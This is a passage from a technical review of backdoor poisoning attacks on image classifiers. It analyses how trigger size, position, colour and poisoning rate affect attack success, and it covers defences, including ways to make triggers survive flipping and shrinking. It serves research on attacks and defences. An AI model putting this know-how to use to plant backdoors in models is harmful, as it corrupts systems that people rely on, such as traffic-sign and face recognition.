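The handwritten digits are an easy case because they vary little and leave a corner blank. Abad and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs and four larger networks, training 11,120 backdoored models and 60 clean ones. The table gives average clean accuracy without poisoning and with square triggers at the highest poisoning rate they used, 2%.

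| Dataset | Network | No poisoning | 2% poisoned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 85.17% | 84.40% | −0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 92.54% | 92.18% | −0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 96.88% | 96.56% | −0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.02% | 92.77% | −0.25 |
| TinyImageNet | AlexNet | 21.73% | 20.89% | −0.84 |
| TinyImageNet | GoogLeNet | 70.07% | 69.79% | −0.28 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet | 83.96% | 81.90% | −2.06 |
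| TinyImageNet | VGG | 72.66% | 72.33% | −0.33 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in most cases and by about two points in the worst. The drop generally grew with the poisoning rate. Whether a network learned a trigger also depended on the trigger's size, position and colour. These averages include triggers that the networks failed to learn, so they do not isolate the accuracy lost to a working backdoor.

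An attacker who supplies the finished model can also train many models and keep the best one. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did this with 50 networks on CIFAR-10. The network they chose was 81.2% accurate on clean images, compared with 81.4% for a network without a backdoor, and 10.1% accurate on triggered images, about the same as guessing.

Abad and colleagues took networks already trained on other images, froze most of the layers (kept their weights fixed) and retrained the rest. With AlexNet, freezing everything except the last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly 0%. They then unfroze the network gradually, and the backdoor began to work once all the fully connected layers at the end could change.

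The linear example suggests a reason. The last layer receives the output of the frozen layers instead of the pixels. If that output is nearly the same with and without the square, the last layer has nothing to link to the false label, just as with a black square on a black background. The other three networks were less restricted because their batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals throughout the network, could still change.

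Abad and colleagues instead believe that networks with a larger capacity are more vulnerable because they can store more patterns. They note that VGG, the network with the most neurons, was usually the easiest to backdoor. They also suspect that AlexNet's dropout layers, which randomly switch off signals during training, play a part, but say they are not sure. The study did not vary capacity while holding the rest of the design constant, so the capacity explanation remains a conjecture.

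Later results suggest that network size is not the whole explanation. *Checkerboard* poisoned 20 clean-label images on CIFAR-10 and trained several networks from scratch. The attack success rate was 89.09% for MobileNetV3, which is designed to be small enough for phones, but only 35.77% for the transformer ViT-Small. ViT-Small also had the lowest clean accuracy, and networks in this test that learned the ordinary task better tended to learn the backdoor better too. With pretrained networks on IN-100, the gap nearly disappeared, with success rates of 79.21% for the transformer Swin-T and 82.13% for ResNet-50.

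### When a backdoor costs nothing in theory

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, asked how large a trigger must be for a model to learn it without losing clean accuracy. They consider two classes and a trigger that adds the same change to every image. The poisoning rate is ρ. Their measure of error, the risk, is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Leaving aside the overlap between clean and triggered images, their upper bounds are

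clean risk ≤ r / (1 − ρ)

triggered risk ≤ r / ρ

where r is the risk on the poisoned mixture. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the first bound is 1.01 times r and the second is 100 times r. A low rate therefore protects clean accuracy almost automatically, while the backdoor itself may remain poorly learned.

The overlap adds a term to both bounds, whose size depends on how much clean images vary in the direction of the trigger. If they don't vary at all, as with the dark corner pixel, Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any strength succeeds. The proof assumes a fixed poisoning rate and a learning method that handles the poisoned data about as well as clean data. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the risk on both clean and triggered images stays within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk on clean images.

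For photographs, whose pixels vary, Wang and colleagues assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The share of clean images beyond a distance s then falls roughly as e^(−s²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation in the trigger's direction. A clean model's error also falls as the number of training images n grows. For that share to shrink as fast as the error, s² has to grow in proportion to ln n. Going from a thousand training images to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be about 41% stronger. The best direction for the trigger is the one in which clean images vary least.

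The promise of success at any strength is limited. Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant in the definition may be very large, so an attack could count as successful despite a high error on triggered images. In their 2026 paper on alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues point out that if small changes such as compression do not alter a model's output on clean images, the model cannot have a trigger smaller than those changes.

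In Wang and colleagues' theory, stronger triggers always help the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached a different result by varying the strength of the trigger in training while keeping it fixed at test time. They assume two Gaussian classes, about as many pixels as training images, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. For one standard loss, the weight that the model gives to the trigger's direction is

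Aα / (B + Cα²)

where α is the strength in training and A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoning rate. This rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls.

A model trained with a bright corner pixel responds less to a faint one than a model trained with a faint pixel does. Suppose a poisoned image needs 8 extra points to produce the wrong output. If the pixel has a brightness of 0.25 in training, its weight must be 32, while at full brightness a weight of 8 is enough. If the pixel later appears at 0.25, the first model adds 8 points and the second adds only 2. However, a very faint trigger needs such a large weight that training, which usually penalises large weights, may not produce it.

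In this theory, clean accuracy rises with α because strongly marked poisoned images are easy to fit and disturb the other weights less. Flynn and colleagues saw both effects in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a 2 × 2 trigger in the corner, averaged over 25 runs. A stronger training trigger can therefore make a backdoor both less effective and harder to notice.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) explains why even an imperfect fit may barely change overall accuracy. If the trigger is unrelated to the classes, a small amount of poison moves the two clean classes by opposite amounts relative to the decision boundary. Suppose both classes start with an error of 2.28%, which puts their centres two standard deviations from the boundary. Moving the boundary by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the errors to 2.87% and 1.79%, but the average rises by only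 0.05 points, to 2.33%.

Accuracy for each class may therefore be more informative than the average. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model with the yellow square, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, while accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The two-class theory does not apply directly to that model because it was an object detector with three classes.

### Why clean-label triggers are harder to learn

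In the linear example, clean-label poisoning gives a much weaker training signal than mislabelling does. A correctly labelled speed-limit sign with a lit corner might score 3 before the corner weight has grown. It pushes that weight up only a twentieth as strongly as a stop sign that scores −3 and is falsely labelled "speed limit".

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, used the error on the poisoned training set to derive upper bounds on the errors on clean and triggered images. The bounds hold for any learning algorithm, but they do not ensure that a few poisoned images will be enough for an attack to succeed. *Checkerboard* tested the attack that Yu and colleagues based on their theory and found a success rate of 10.18% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images.

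*Checkerboard* starts from the idea that the trigger should stand out from the natural variation between images. If a pattern shifts every image by the same amount in one direction, the paper measures its separation from clean images as

½ × (shift / standard deviation)²

A shift of 10 in a direction where images have a standard deviation of 50 gives 0.02. The same shift in a direction with a standard deviation of 5 gives 2, a hundred times more. The calculation therefore favours directions in which clean images vary little, as do the theories of Wang and Flynn and their colleagues.

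Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel is unusual. The paper proves that this pattern gives the greatest separation, assuming that the trigger changes all three colour channels equally and that natural images are smooth between horizontal and vertical neighbours. The proof covers only how far the trigger stands out, not whether a network learns to use it, which the paper leaves to experiment.

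The experiments support the choice of pattern better than the measure behind it. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the checkerboard had a success rate of 95.72% and random noise 0.64%. But a pattern computed from the dataset's colour statistics, with no restriction on the channels, reached only 10.23%, although it should score well on the measure. Horizontal and vertical stripes score equally under the smoothness model, yet their success rates were 58.44% and 84.01%. A trigger evidently has to be easy for the network to detect as well as rare in clean images.

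When both conditions hold, very few poisoned images may be enough. With a single poisoned image among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the checkerboard had a success rate of 74.41%, even though that image was correctly labelled.

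## Where the trigger sits and how large it is

The trigger region R specifies how many pixels the trigger covers, where they are in the image, and whether they stay there or move from one poisoned image to the next. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls fixed triggers static and varying ones dynamic, and attributes the later preference for dynamic triggers to defences that had become able to identify static ones.

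A network may learn a trigger more easily in some parts of an image than in others. The backdoor may also fail if the trigger later appears in a different position from the one used in training.

### Size, position and poisoning rate in one experiment

Most papers on attacks vary one property of the trigger and hold the rest constant, and they rarely use the same values as one another. In 2023, Abad and colleagues compared the effects of varying several properties together. They retrained four pretrained networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The trigger was a plain square with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height. It sat in one of the four corners or in the middle, and 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images carried it. They trained each combination five times because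 results vary by chance between runs.

In images enlarged to widths of 64, 128 and 224 pixels, a square with sides 8% of the image width is about 5, 10 and 18 pixels wide, respectively. Doubling the side from 4% to 8% quadruples the square's area, from 0.16% to 0.64% of the image.

Trigger size often determined whether the backdoor worked at all. With a black square in the bottom right corner and 1% of the training images poisoned, increasing the trigger size from 6% to 8% raised ResNet's attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. With the square in the top right corner, the same increase raised GoogLeNet's rate from around 10% to more than 80%. Abad and colleagues include images that already belong to the target class when they calculate this rate, so with ten classes, a rate of about 10% means the trigger had no effect.

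A higher poisoning rate helped small triggers but made little difference to large ones. Abad and colleagues conclude that size contributes more to success than the poisoning rate does. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the trigger area and the number of poisoned images both varied by a factor of four, but the ranking may not hold outside these ranges. In *ATTEQ-NN*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 with a fixed 4 × 4 pixel trigger. Raising the poisoning rate from 3% to 5% increased the success rate from 10.34% to 93.93%.

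Later tests also found that larger triggers usually work better. *BadBone* tried trigger sizes from 5 to 30 on pretrained backbones, and the success rate rose to 98%. Part of such a rise may not come from the backdoor. With a clean backbone, 13.46% of triggered images received the target label at size 5 and 17.02% at size 10, so the baseline for comparison depends on the trigger size. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) also reports generally stronger attacks with larger triggers, though its attacks that make objects disappear succeeded every time at every size.

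### Why the best position differed between datasets

Abad and colleagues found that the best trigger position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, triggers smaller than 8% worked about equally well in all four corners, but in the middle they succeeded only around 10% of the time on every network except AlexNet. At 8%, the position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, triggers in the middle worked on all four networks, while triggers in the corners mostly failed, even at the largest size.

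They suggest that the position of the objects explains this. Digits and CIFAR-10 objects are usually in the centre of the picture, while those in TinyImageNet generally are not. A square in the middle of a digit image covers part of the digit that the network has to recognise.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Abad and colleagues did not measure where the objects were, or move them and retrain. Off-centre objects could explain why the middle is no longer a bad place for the trigger on TinyImageNet, but not why the corners are so much worse. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet learned the trigger well only in the middle, so the network matters as well as the images.

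The effect of the trigger's position is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Abad and colleagues conclude that such networks sometimes use a feature's absolute location. VGG and AlexNet can do this through the fully connected layers after the filters, which have separate weights for each location.

Newer tests found smaller differences. In *BadBone*, an untargeted attack with a trigger of size 10 raised the misclassification rate over the baseline by 42.02% when the trigger was in the centre and by 41.50% when it was in the bottom right corner. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a vision-language model with six placements, one of them random, and four sizes from 15 × 15 to 30 × 30 pixels, and the attack worked in all 24 combinations. Both tests used larger triggers, relative to what the network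 could detect, than the ones that failed in the 2023 comparison. In that comparison, position also stopped mattering on two of the datasets once the square was large enough.

### Moving the trigger after training

In all these tests, except for the random placement, the trigger was in the same place in training and in use. In the 2020 test by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, moving the 3 × 3 square by two or three pixels made the backdoor fail on most images. A three-pixel move shifts the square by its full width, so it no longer overlaps its original position. The square's side was 9.4% of the image's width, a larger share than for any of the squares in the 2023 comparison.

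The training procedure probably made this backdoor unusually dependent on position. A quarter of the training images had the trigger, always on exactly the same pixels. Li and colleagues padded and randomly cropped the images, a standard way to add variety, but they did this before adding the trigger. The picture therefore shifted by up to four pixels while the square trigger stayed still. If an attacker only contributes images to a dataset, the victim's cropping comes afterwards and moves the trigger too, so the backdoor may tolerate small shifts better.

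A user can exploit this weakness without knowing the trigger, by changing every image slightly before the model classifies it. Li and colleagues tested two such changes against a trigger made of a black-and-white square. The first flips the image from left to right, which moves the square from the bottom right corner to the bottom left. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.1% for VGG-19 and 0.8% for ResNet-34, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The second shrinks the image by a few pixels and restores its size by adding a black border of random width on each side. Shrinking by four pixels cut the success rate to about 1.5%, but clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points for VGG-19 and 2.7 for ResNet-34.

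Two further results point to displacement as the cause. One clean-label attack used a trigger that looks the same after a flip. Flipping left its success rate on VGG-19 practically unchanged, at 95.7%, but shrinking and padding the image by four pixels cut it to 3.7%. Random noise, which leaves the trigger where it is, gave almost no protection. At the strongest noise level tested on ResNet-34, clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the opaque square's success rate was still 100%.

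### Training with a moving trigger

The same paper shows how an attacker can get round this defence. Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned images during training, so the network saw the trigger in many places and at slightly different sizes. For the models they tested against the defence, they also transformed the clean training images, because otherwise the black borders from the padding might have become a trigger themselves and made the attack seem more robust than it was.

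The table gives the success rates for VGG-19. The blended attack uses a mostly transparent version of the square.

| Attack | Trigger in training | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Fixed | 100.0% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| *BadNets* | Transformed | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blended | Fixed | 100.0% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
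| Blended | Transformed | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label | Fixed | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label | Transformed | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

The two attacks with false labels recovered almost completely. The clean-label attack also recovered, but without a defence its success rate was almost ten points lower than with a fixed trigger. Li and colleagues explain that this attack had fewer poisoned images, and a trigger that varies more needs more examples. Its success without a defence fell further as they widened the range of sizes in training.

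In models trained with shrinking of up to four pixels, the attack's success rate stayed high for shrinking within that range and dropped sharply beyond it. A defender can therefore weaken the attack by shrinking images more than the attacker allowed for, but this lowers accuracy on clean images, and the defender does not know what range the attacker used.

### Photographed triggers

A physical trigger, such as a sticker, can change size and position in the image without anyone intending it. Its width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a sticker that is 30 pixels wide at 10 metres is 15 pixels wide at 20 metres and covers a quarter of the area. Turning the sticker away from the camera narrows it by roughly the cosine of the angle, so it loses 3% of its width at 15 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. Its position in the image depends on where the camera points.

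Li and colleagues' 2021 photographs of printed images, in which the fixed trigger failed, fit this account. But there were only a handful of photographs and no success rates for different distances, so they do not show how often a fixed trigger fails in front of a camera.

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a published face-recognition model that somebody else had backdoored with a partly transparent square. The model distinguishes 2,622 people and gave the target identity for 89% of test images with the original trigger. They then shifted, rotated, resized, slanted or partly covered the square before adding it to the images, and measured the effect of each change separately.

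In most cases, the success rate fell steadily as the change to the trigger grew. Shrinking the trigger reduced success much more than enlarging it, which suggests that a sticker fails sooner when it is too far away than when it is too close. Covering the upper left or inner part of the square lowered the success rate much more than removing the same number of pixels at random, so the network did not rely on all parts of the trigger equally. This backdoor was more tolerant of changes than the one in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Changes too slight for a person to notice never brought the success rate below 50%.

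Moving the square towards the centre of the picture increased its success, but not in a second model, which estimated people's ages. The age model is a poor test of triggers, however, because it gave the target label to at least 40% of images even when the square was completely covered.

The trigger seemed to work best on pictures where it did not touch the face. Pasquini and Böhme traced at least part of this effect to the pictures used. The faces in these pictures were small, and a model without the backdoor recognised only 54% of them, compared with 97% or more of the others. Without the trigger, the backdoored model assigned 32% of them to the target identity, compared with between 3% and 6% of the others. Much of the apparent advantage of placing the trigger away from the face may therefore come from the backdoored model's tendency to assign difficult faces to the target.

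In a physical test, eight volunteers held a printed square beside their faces in front of a webcam, using a frame on the screen to position it. For comparison, the researchers inserted a digital square at the same place in a second image. The printed and digital squares had similar success rates, although the model was generally less confident with the printed one. The test didn't measure how often people would hold the square in a suitable place without the frame.

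Gong and colleagues printed 300 triggered images and photographed them with a phone from 30 centimetres, straight on and tilted by 15 degrees up or down. The success rate was above 37.78% in all the lighting conditions and angles they tested, and it was lower at a tilt. They cropped each photograph to the edges of the printed image and resized it before classification, which undid most of the change in position and size. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a sticker would work at an unknown distance.

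### Placing the trigger where a network looks

*ATTEQ-NN* examines whether an attacker can find a more effective position for the trigger than a corner. Its premise is that some pixels influence a classifier more than others. For example, many networks rely on the antlers to recognise a deer. Gong and colleagues computed an attention map, which weights each pixel by its contribution to the result, and put the trigger on the pixels with the highest weights.

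The attention map came from a separate network rather than the one under attack, on the assumption that good classifiers of different designs rely on much the same features. This network produced maps for clean images of the target class, and the map closest to their average determined the trigger region for every poisoned image. For images 32 pixels wide, the original map had only 8 × 8 cells, each covering 4 × 4 pixels, and interpolation supplied the finer detail.

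They measured what this added by comparing it with a square of the same number of pixels in the bottom right corner. Both attacks used colours computed for the model, and both triggers were opaque. The table gives the smallest and largest triggers for each dataset.

| Dataset | Trigger size | Corner square | Guided by attention | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 32 pixels wide | 1 × 1 | 18.50% | 29.00% | 10.50 |
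| | 4 × 4 | 51.00% | 98.00% | 47.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 × 1 | 44.89% | 55.63% | 10.74 |
| | 4 × 4 | 95.62% | 98.10% | 2.48 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 1 × 1 | 78.67% | 87.67% | 9.00 |
| | 4 × 4 | 91.74% | 93.40% | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 × 1 | 93.54% | 95.41% | 1.87 |
| | 4 × 4 | 99.19% | 99.28% | 0.09 |
| ImageNette | 2 × 2 | 51.69% | 78.62% | 26.93 |
| | 12 × 12 | 80.05% | 90.33% | 10.28 |
| Flowers, 224 pixels wide | 8 × 8 | 46.50% | 69.00% | 22.50 |
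| | 20 × 20 | 56.50% | 86.00% | 29.50 |

The average gain over all 24 comparisons was about 15 points. Gong and colleagues say that the advantage shrinks as the trigger grows, because a larger corner square is more likely to include important pixels. That fits the traffic signs and CIFAR-100, but on both flower datasets the gain was larger for the largest trigger than for the smallest. The corner square's own success rate predicts the gain better. Where that rate was above 90%, attention added at most about seven points.

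The comparison varies shape as well as position, because the selected pixels need not form a square or even touch each other. A one-pixel trigger has no shape, so the two attacks then differ only in the pixel's position and the colour computed for it. With one-pixel triggers, the gain was between 9 and 11 points on three datasets and about 2 on the fourth. The larger gains for bigger triggers may be partly due to their shape.

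These results seem to conflict with those of Abad and colleagues, whose small squares did worst near the middle of CIFAR-10 pictures, where the influential pixels probably are. But the triggers differed. A plain square over the object competes with the object's own features, while Gong and colleagues computed colours that strongly activate a neuron linked to the target class. They also retrained the network more freely. Liao and colleagues likewise use a heatmap to choose where on the road to place the trigger in their attack on lane detectors.

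### Vision transformers

The drop after a small shift was measured in convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, converts each into a list of numbers using the same weights, and then combines information from all of them. With patches of that size, a small square moved by 16 pixels lands at the same point in the next patch and is converted in the same way, but one moved by 8 pixels lands at a different point in a patch.

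Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, repeated the 2020 shift test with a 4 × 4 white square in the bottom right corner. In vision transformers, the trigger also worked well in the bottom right corner of other patches, and it succeeded more often away from its trained position than it did in convolutional networks. Squares at the centre of a patch generally worked better than squares at the edge, although Deng and Zhou warn that the results were unstable between training runs. They also reduced the trigger to one pixel, about 0.002% of a 224 × 224 image, chosen to contrast with its patch. With 10% of the training images poisoned, this pixel changed a standard vision transformer's output to the target label for 98.69% of test images.

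In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how well a trigger works outside the position used in training. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they tried a 3 × 3 trigger in all 900 possible positions. The average success rate was around 10%, about what one would expect if the trigger worked only in its original position. For a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet, they trained with a patch-sized trigger in the centre and tested it in all 196 patches. The average success rate was 99.30% when the trigger replaced the pixels and 79.76% when they added a faint version to the image. Success rates were lowest in the corner patches. A faint trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only in the same row and column of patches.

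The comparison exaggerates the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. The convolutional test moved the trigger one pixel at a time, while the transformer test moved it only in whole patches, which suits a transformer best. The networks also differed in their training data and in whether they were pretrained. Liu and colleagues report that more advanced convolutional networks on a larger dataset also showed only a very limited effect, but we can't infer from this how the transformer would respond to moves of a few pixels.

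Another result in the same paper shows that a trigger can fail away from its trained position even in a transformer. An ordinary *BadNets* trigger the size of a patch had a success rate of 97.77% to 99.93% at the trained position across four datasets, but only 1.17% to 14.54% when averaged over all patches. Liu and colleagues do not explain why this trigger worked so much less well at other positions than the triggers in their first experiment. The trained position and the pattern may both matter.

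Varying the position in training also helped here, but the result depended on which positions were used. When they alternated a faint trigger between two patches nearer the centre, the average over all patches was about ten points higher than the 79.76% for a single central patch. Alternating between two opposite corners gave only 68.82%. Their full attack, which used nine positions and adjusted the trigger during training, averaged at least 97.70% on every dataset.

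A trigger that works in many places may still work less well at some sizes. *DETOUR* found that attacks on a transformer-based object detector succeeded less often when the trigger was much larger or smaller than in training.

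## Which colours the trigger uses and in which colour space

An attacker chooses the colours of a trigger's pixels and the colour space used to describe or change them. The colour space can matter when the trigger changes an image's existing colours, for example by making every pixel slightly redder, because the same instruction may alter some pixels more than others. It makes no difference to a yellow square, which is the same yellow in every colour space.

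### One green pixel in two colour spaces

RGB has no separate number for brightness. When a surface gets lighter, its red, green and blue values all rise. YCbCr, the digital relative of YUV that JPEG files use, stores brightness as Y. Green counts most towards Y because human eyes are most sensitive to it. Cb and Cr measure how far the blue and red values lie above or below the brightness, with 128 as the neutral point:

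Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + (B − Y) / 1.772

Cr = 128 + (R − Y) / 1.402

One of the triggers in the 2023 comparison by Abad and colleagues was a green square with the RGB values (102, 179, 92). In YCbCr, its brightness is 30.50 + 105.07 + 10.49 = 146.06, Cb is 128 + (92 − 146.06) / 1.772 = 97.49, and Cr is 128 + (102 − 146.06) / 1.402 = 96.57. These values round to (146, 97, 97). Converting them back to RGB gives (103, 179, 91), so rounding has changed red and blue by one each.

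Every grey has Cb and Cr values of 128, from black at (0, 128, 128) to white at (255, 128, 128). A black-and-white copy of a picture keeps only Y, so the green square would look the same as a grey one with a value of 146.

Raising Cr by 10 adds 14 to every pixel's red value and subtracts 7 from its green value. A uniform shift in YCbCr is therefore also a uniform shift in RGB, apart from rounding and values that reach 0 or 255. This is not true of HSV, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value (the largest of the three RGB numbers). Shifting the hue by 60 degrees changes a green pixel with RGB values (102, 179, 92) to turquoise (92, 179, 169), but leaves grey pixels unchanged.

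### Black, white and a random green

Abad and colleagues trained networks with black, white and green squares. They chose the green at random because they suspected that extreme values such as black and white might bias the results. They did not use green on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have only one channel. White squares worked in the dark corners of these images, where black squares are invisible.

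Green squares did better than black or white ones in several tests on photographs. In the middle of CIFAR-10 pictures, the small squares that failed were black or white, while green ones worked. On TinyImageNet, green worked best in the middle, and the largest green squares reached success rates of up to 40% in the corners, where most other squares failed.

White squares sometimes worked much better than black ones as triggers. With the smallest square and the lowest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate on GoogLeNet was about 10% for black and almost 90% for white. The two squares were in different positions, with black in the top right corner and white in the bottom left. But small white squares also did better when both colours were in the top right.

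Contrast explains why black failed on MNIST but not why green did so well, because white and black differ more in brightness from most backgrounds than green does. Green may have done well because that particular shade is rarer in clean images. Photographs often contain near-black shadows and near-white highlights, and small patches of these may resemble black or white triggers. One random green is too little evidence for this explanation, and the study did not count how often each colour occurred in the clean images. Abad and colleagues conclude only that the best colour depends on the dataset and the network.

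### Accessories that match the target's hair colour

In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested whether a trigger works better when its colour resembles the target class. Their model classifies hair in photographs of faces as black, blond, brown or grey. The triggers are black or white masks and sunglasses, which an image-editing model added to the photographs.

The researchers used federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own data and send their changes to a central server. Two of the ten participants were attackers, who together held 600 triggered images, 6% of all the training images. The researchers trained a new model for each colour and kept the accessory, the people and the number of poisoned images the same.

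The table gives the attack success rates. In the defended setting, the attackers used a stronger training method and the server filtered out updates that differed too much from the others.

| Accessory | True hair → target | Black | White | Black, defended | White, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black → blond | 84.70% | 91.70% | 71.80% | 86.10% |
| Mask | Blond → black | 99.90% | 91.30% | 99.80% | 95.50% |
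| Sunglasses | Black → blond | 87.90% | 94.10% | 90.10% | 96.90% |
| Sunglasses | Blond → black | 96.60% | 93.00% | 97.70% | 94.90% |

In all eight comparisons, the white mask worked better when the target was blond and the black mask worked better when the target was black. This consistent direction is more convincing than the size of any one gap, because some of the gaps are weak evidence on their own. The black mask's rate of 84.70% has a standard deviation of 11.10 points, larger than its 7-point gap to the white mask. In the defended setting, the black mask's standard deviation was 35.49 points.

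Herath and colleagues attribute the pattern to the trigger's similarity to the target class, but their experiment cannot distinguish this from an effect of contrast with the person's own hair. A white mask on a black-haired person resembles the target class, blond, but also contrasts with the person's hair. The same is true of a black mask on a blond person when the target class is black. Testing both masks on brown-haired people, with either blond or black as the target class, would help separate the two explanations.

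White objects may also make any hair classifier, even one without a backdoor, slightly more likely to predict "blond". The published tables do not include a clean model's results on the same triggered images, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

### Five squares on traffic signs

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *BadDet+*. They planted backdoors in object detectors, using a blue square as the trigger because their photographs of real signs contained one. To check whether their results depended on blue, they repeated the attacks with green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares on two detectors, the convolutional FCOS and the transformer-based DINO. They write that the changes had "a minimal impact on performance".

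One attack makes the detector give a sign a false label and the other makes the sign disappear from the output. The success rates were:

| Attack | Detector | Blue | Green | Red | Yellow | Multi-coloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label | FCOS | 93.13% | 98.22% | 97.15% | 97.51% | 97.15% |
| False label | DINO | 90.43% | 97.33% | 96.44% | 95.38% | 93.39% |
| Disappearance | FCOS | 83.68% | 96.27% | 93.04% | 96.27% | 93.36% |
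| Disappearance | DINO | 92.31% | 99.35% | 97.57% | 95.49% | 95.95% |

The four new squares are within four points of one another in every row, but blue is always lowest, by as much as 12.6 points. In the disappearance attack on FCOS, the detector still found about 16% of the signs with a blue square, compared with about 4% of those with a green one. Dunnett and colleagues mention that blue often had the lowest rate, but they do not explain why. They also do not report how much the results varied between training runs, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

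The two studies therefore found more similar effect sizes than their conclusions suggest. The gap between the best and worst colours was 5.1 to 12.6 points on the signs and 2.8 to 14.3 points on the faces, although comparing five colours is more likely to produce a large gap than comparing two. The studies differ more clearly in that only the face study found a rule for which colour works best.

Contrast with the background does not reliably predict which colours work best on traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues chose red and yellow partly because they often blend into the signs, yet both worked better than blue. Differences in brightness might explain part of the result. Pure blue has a brightness (Y) value of only 29, compared with 76 for red, 150 for green and 226 for yellow, so a blue square may be hard to distinguish from dark areas. But yellow, the brightest, did not consistently work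 best.

The disappearance attack produces the largest gap in the table. A colour match between the square and the target class cannot explain this attack's results, because it has no target class.

Trigger size is also unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. The squares on the signs were at most a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side, whereas a mask covers much of a face. Abad and colleagues saw the largest differences between colours with small squares, so based on size alone, colour should have had a stronger effect on the signs.

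The task is a more plausible reason. Colour defines the classes in the hair study, so a light or dark object may already count as weak evidence for one of them, whereas traffic signs also differ in shape and symbols. The strength of the attack may matter too. Dunnett and colleagues aimed to poison half of the training images and added a penalty to the training loss that directly suppressed the correct label. When nearly every attack succeeds, colour can make little difference. Neither study varied the task while keeping the triggers the same. Herath and colleagues tested the same accessories with a stronger attack, and two of the four gaps between black and white shrank while the other two grew. But the server's defence changed at the same time, so both explanations remain conjectures.

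### Changing the colour after training

In all three comparisons, the model had learned each colour before the test, so the results do not cover cases where the colour in use differs from the colour in training.

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a trigger's colour differs from the one used in training. Their trigger was a black-and-grey square whose grey pixels had a value of 128 in training, and they then tried values from 0 to 255. Darkening the grey pixels weakened the backdoor, but brightening them did not.

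The network may respond more strongly to brighter pixels in those positions, as the linear model with the corner pixel does. It may instead respond to the difference between the grey and black pixels, which also grows as the grey gets lighter. Brightening the black pixels as well would distinguish between these explanations. The test covers only shades of grey, so it does not show what a change of hue would do.

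Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, changed the hue of a much larger trigger. They attacked a video model for self-driving cars that takes four frames from a front camera and predicts the next four. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider in yellow approaches in the first four frames and is missing from the rest. From these clips, the model learned to predict an empty road after seeing such a rider.

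When poisoned clips made up 5% of the training data, the yellow rider vanished from all the predicted frames in 92.5% of the tests. The rate was 34.2% for a rider in blue clothes in similar scenes and 39.9% for a yellow bicycle, so the model relied on colour and shape together.

Some of the remaining 34.2% is probably ordinary error, since a model trained without poisoned clips also lost the yellow rider in 18.8% of the tests. Shuai and colleagues do not give that baseline for the blue rider, so the backdoor's response to the wrong colour is uncertain.

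Changing the colour from yellow to blue caused a 58-point drop, far larger than any difference between colours on the faces or the signs. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that many colours can serve as a trigger if the model learns them, while a new colour may fail on a model that has learned another.

### A colour shift over the whole image

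A trigger can also consist of a change in colour without any particular final colours. In 2023, Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, added the same three numbers to every pixel:

p′ = p + t

Here p holds the pixel's three coordinates in some colour space and t is the shift, which is the same for every pixel and every image. The shifted images look as if they were taken through a slightly tinted lens.

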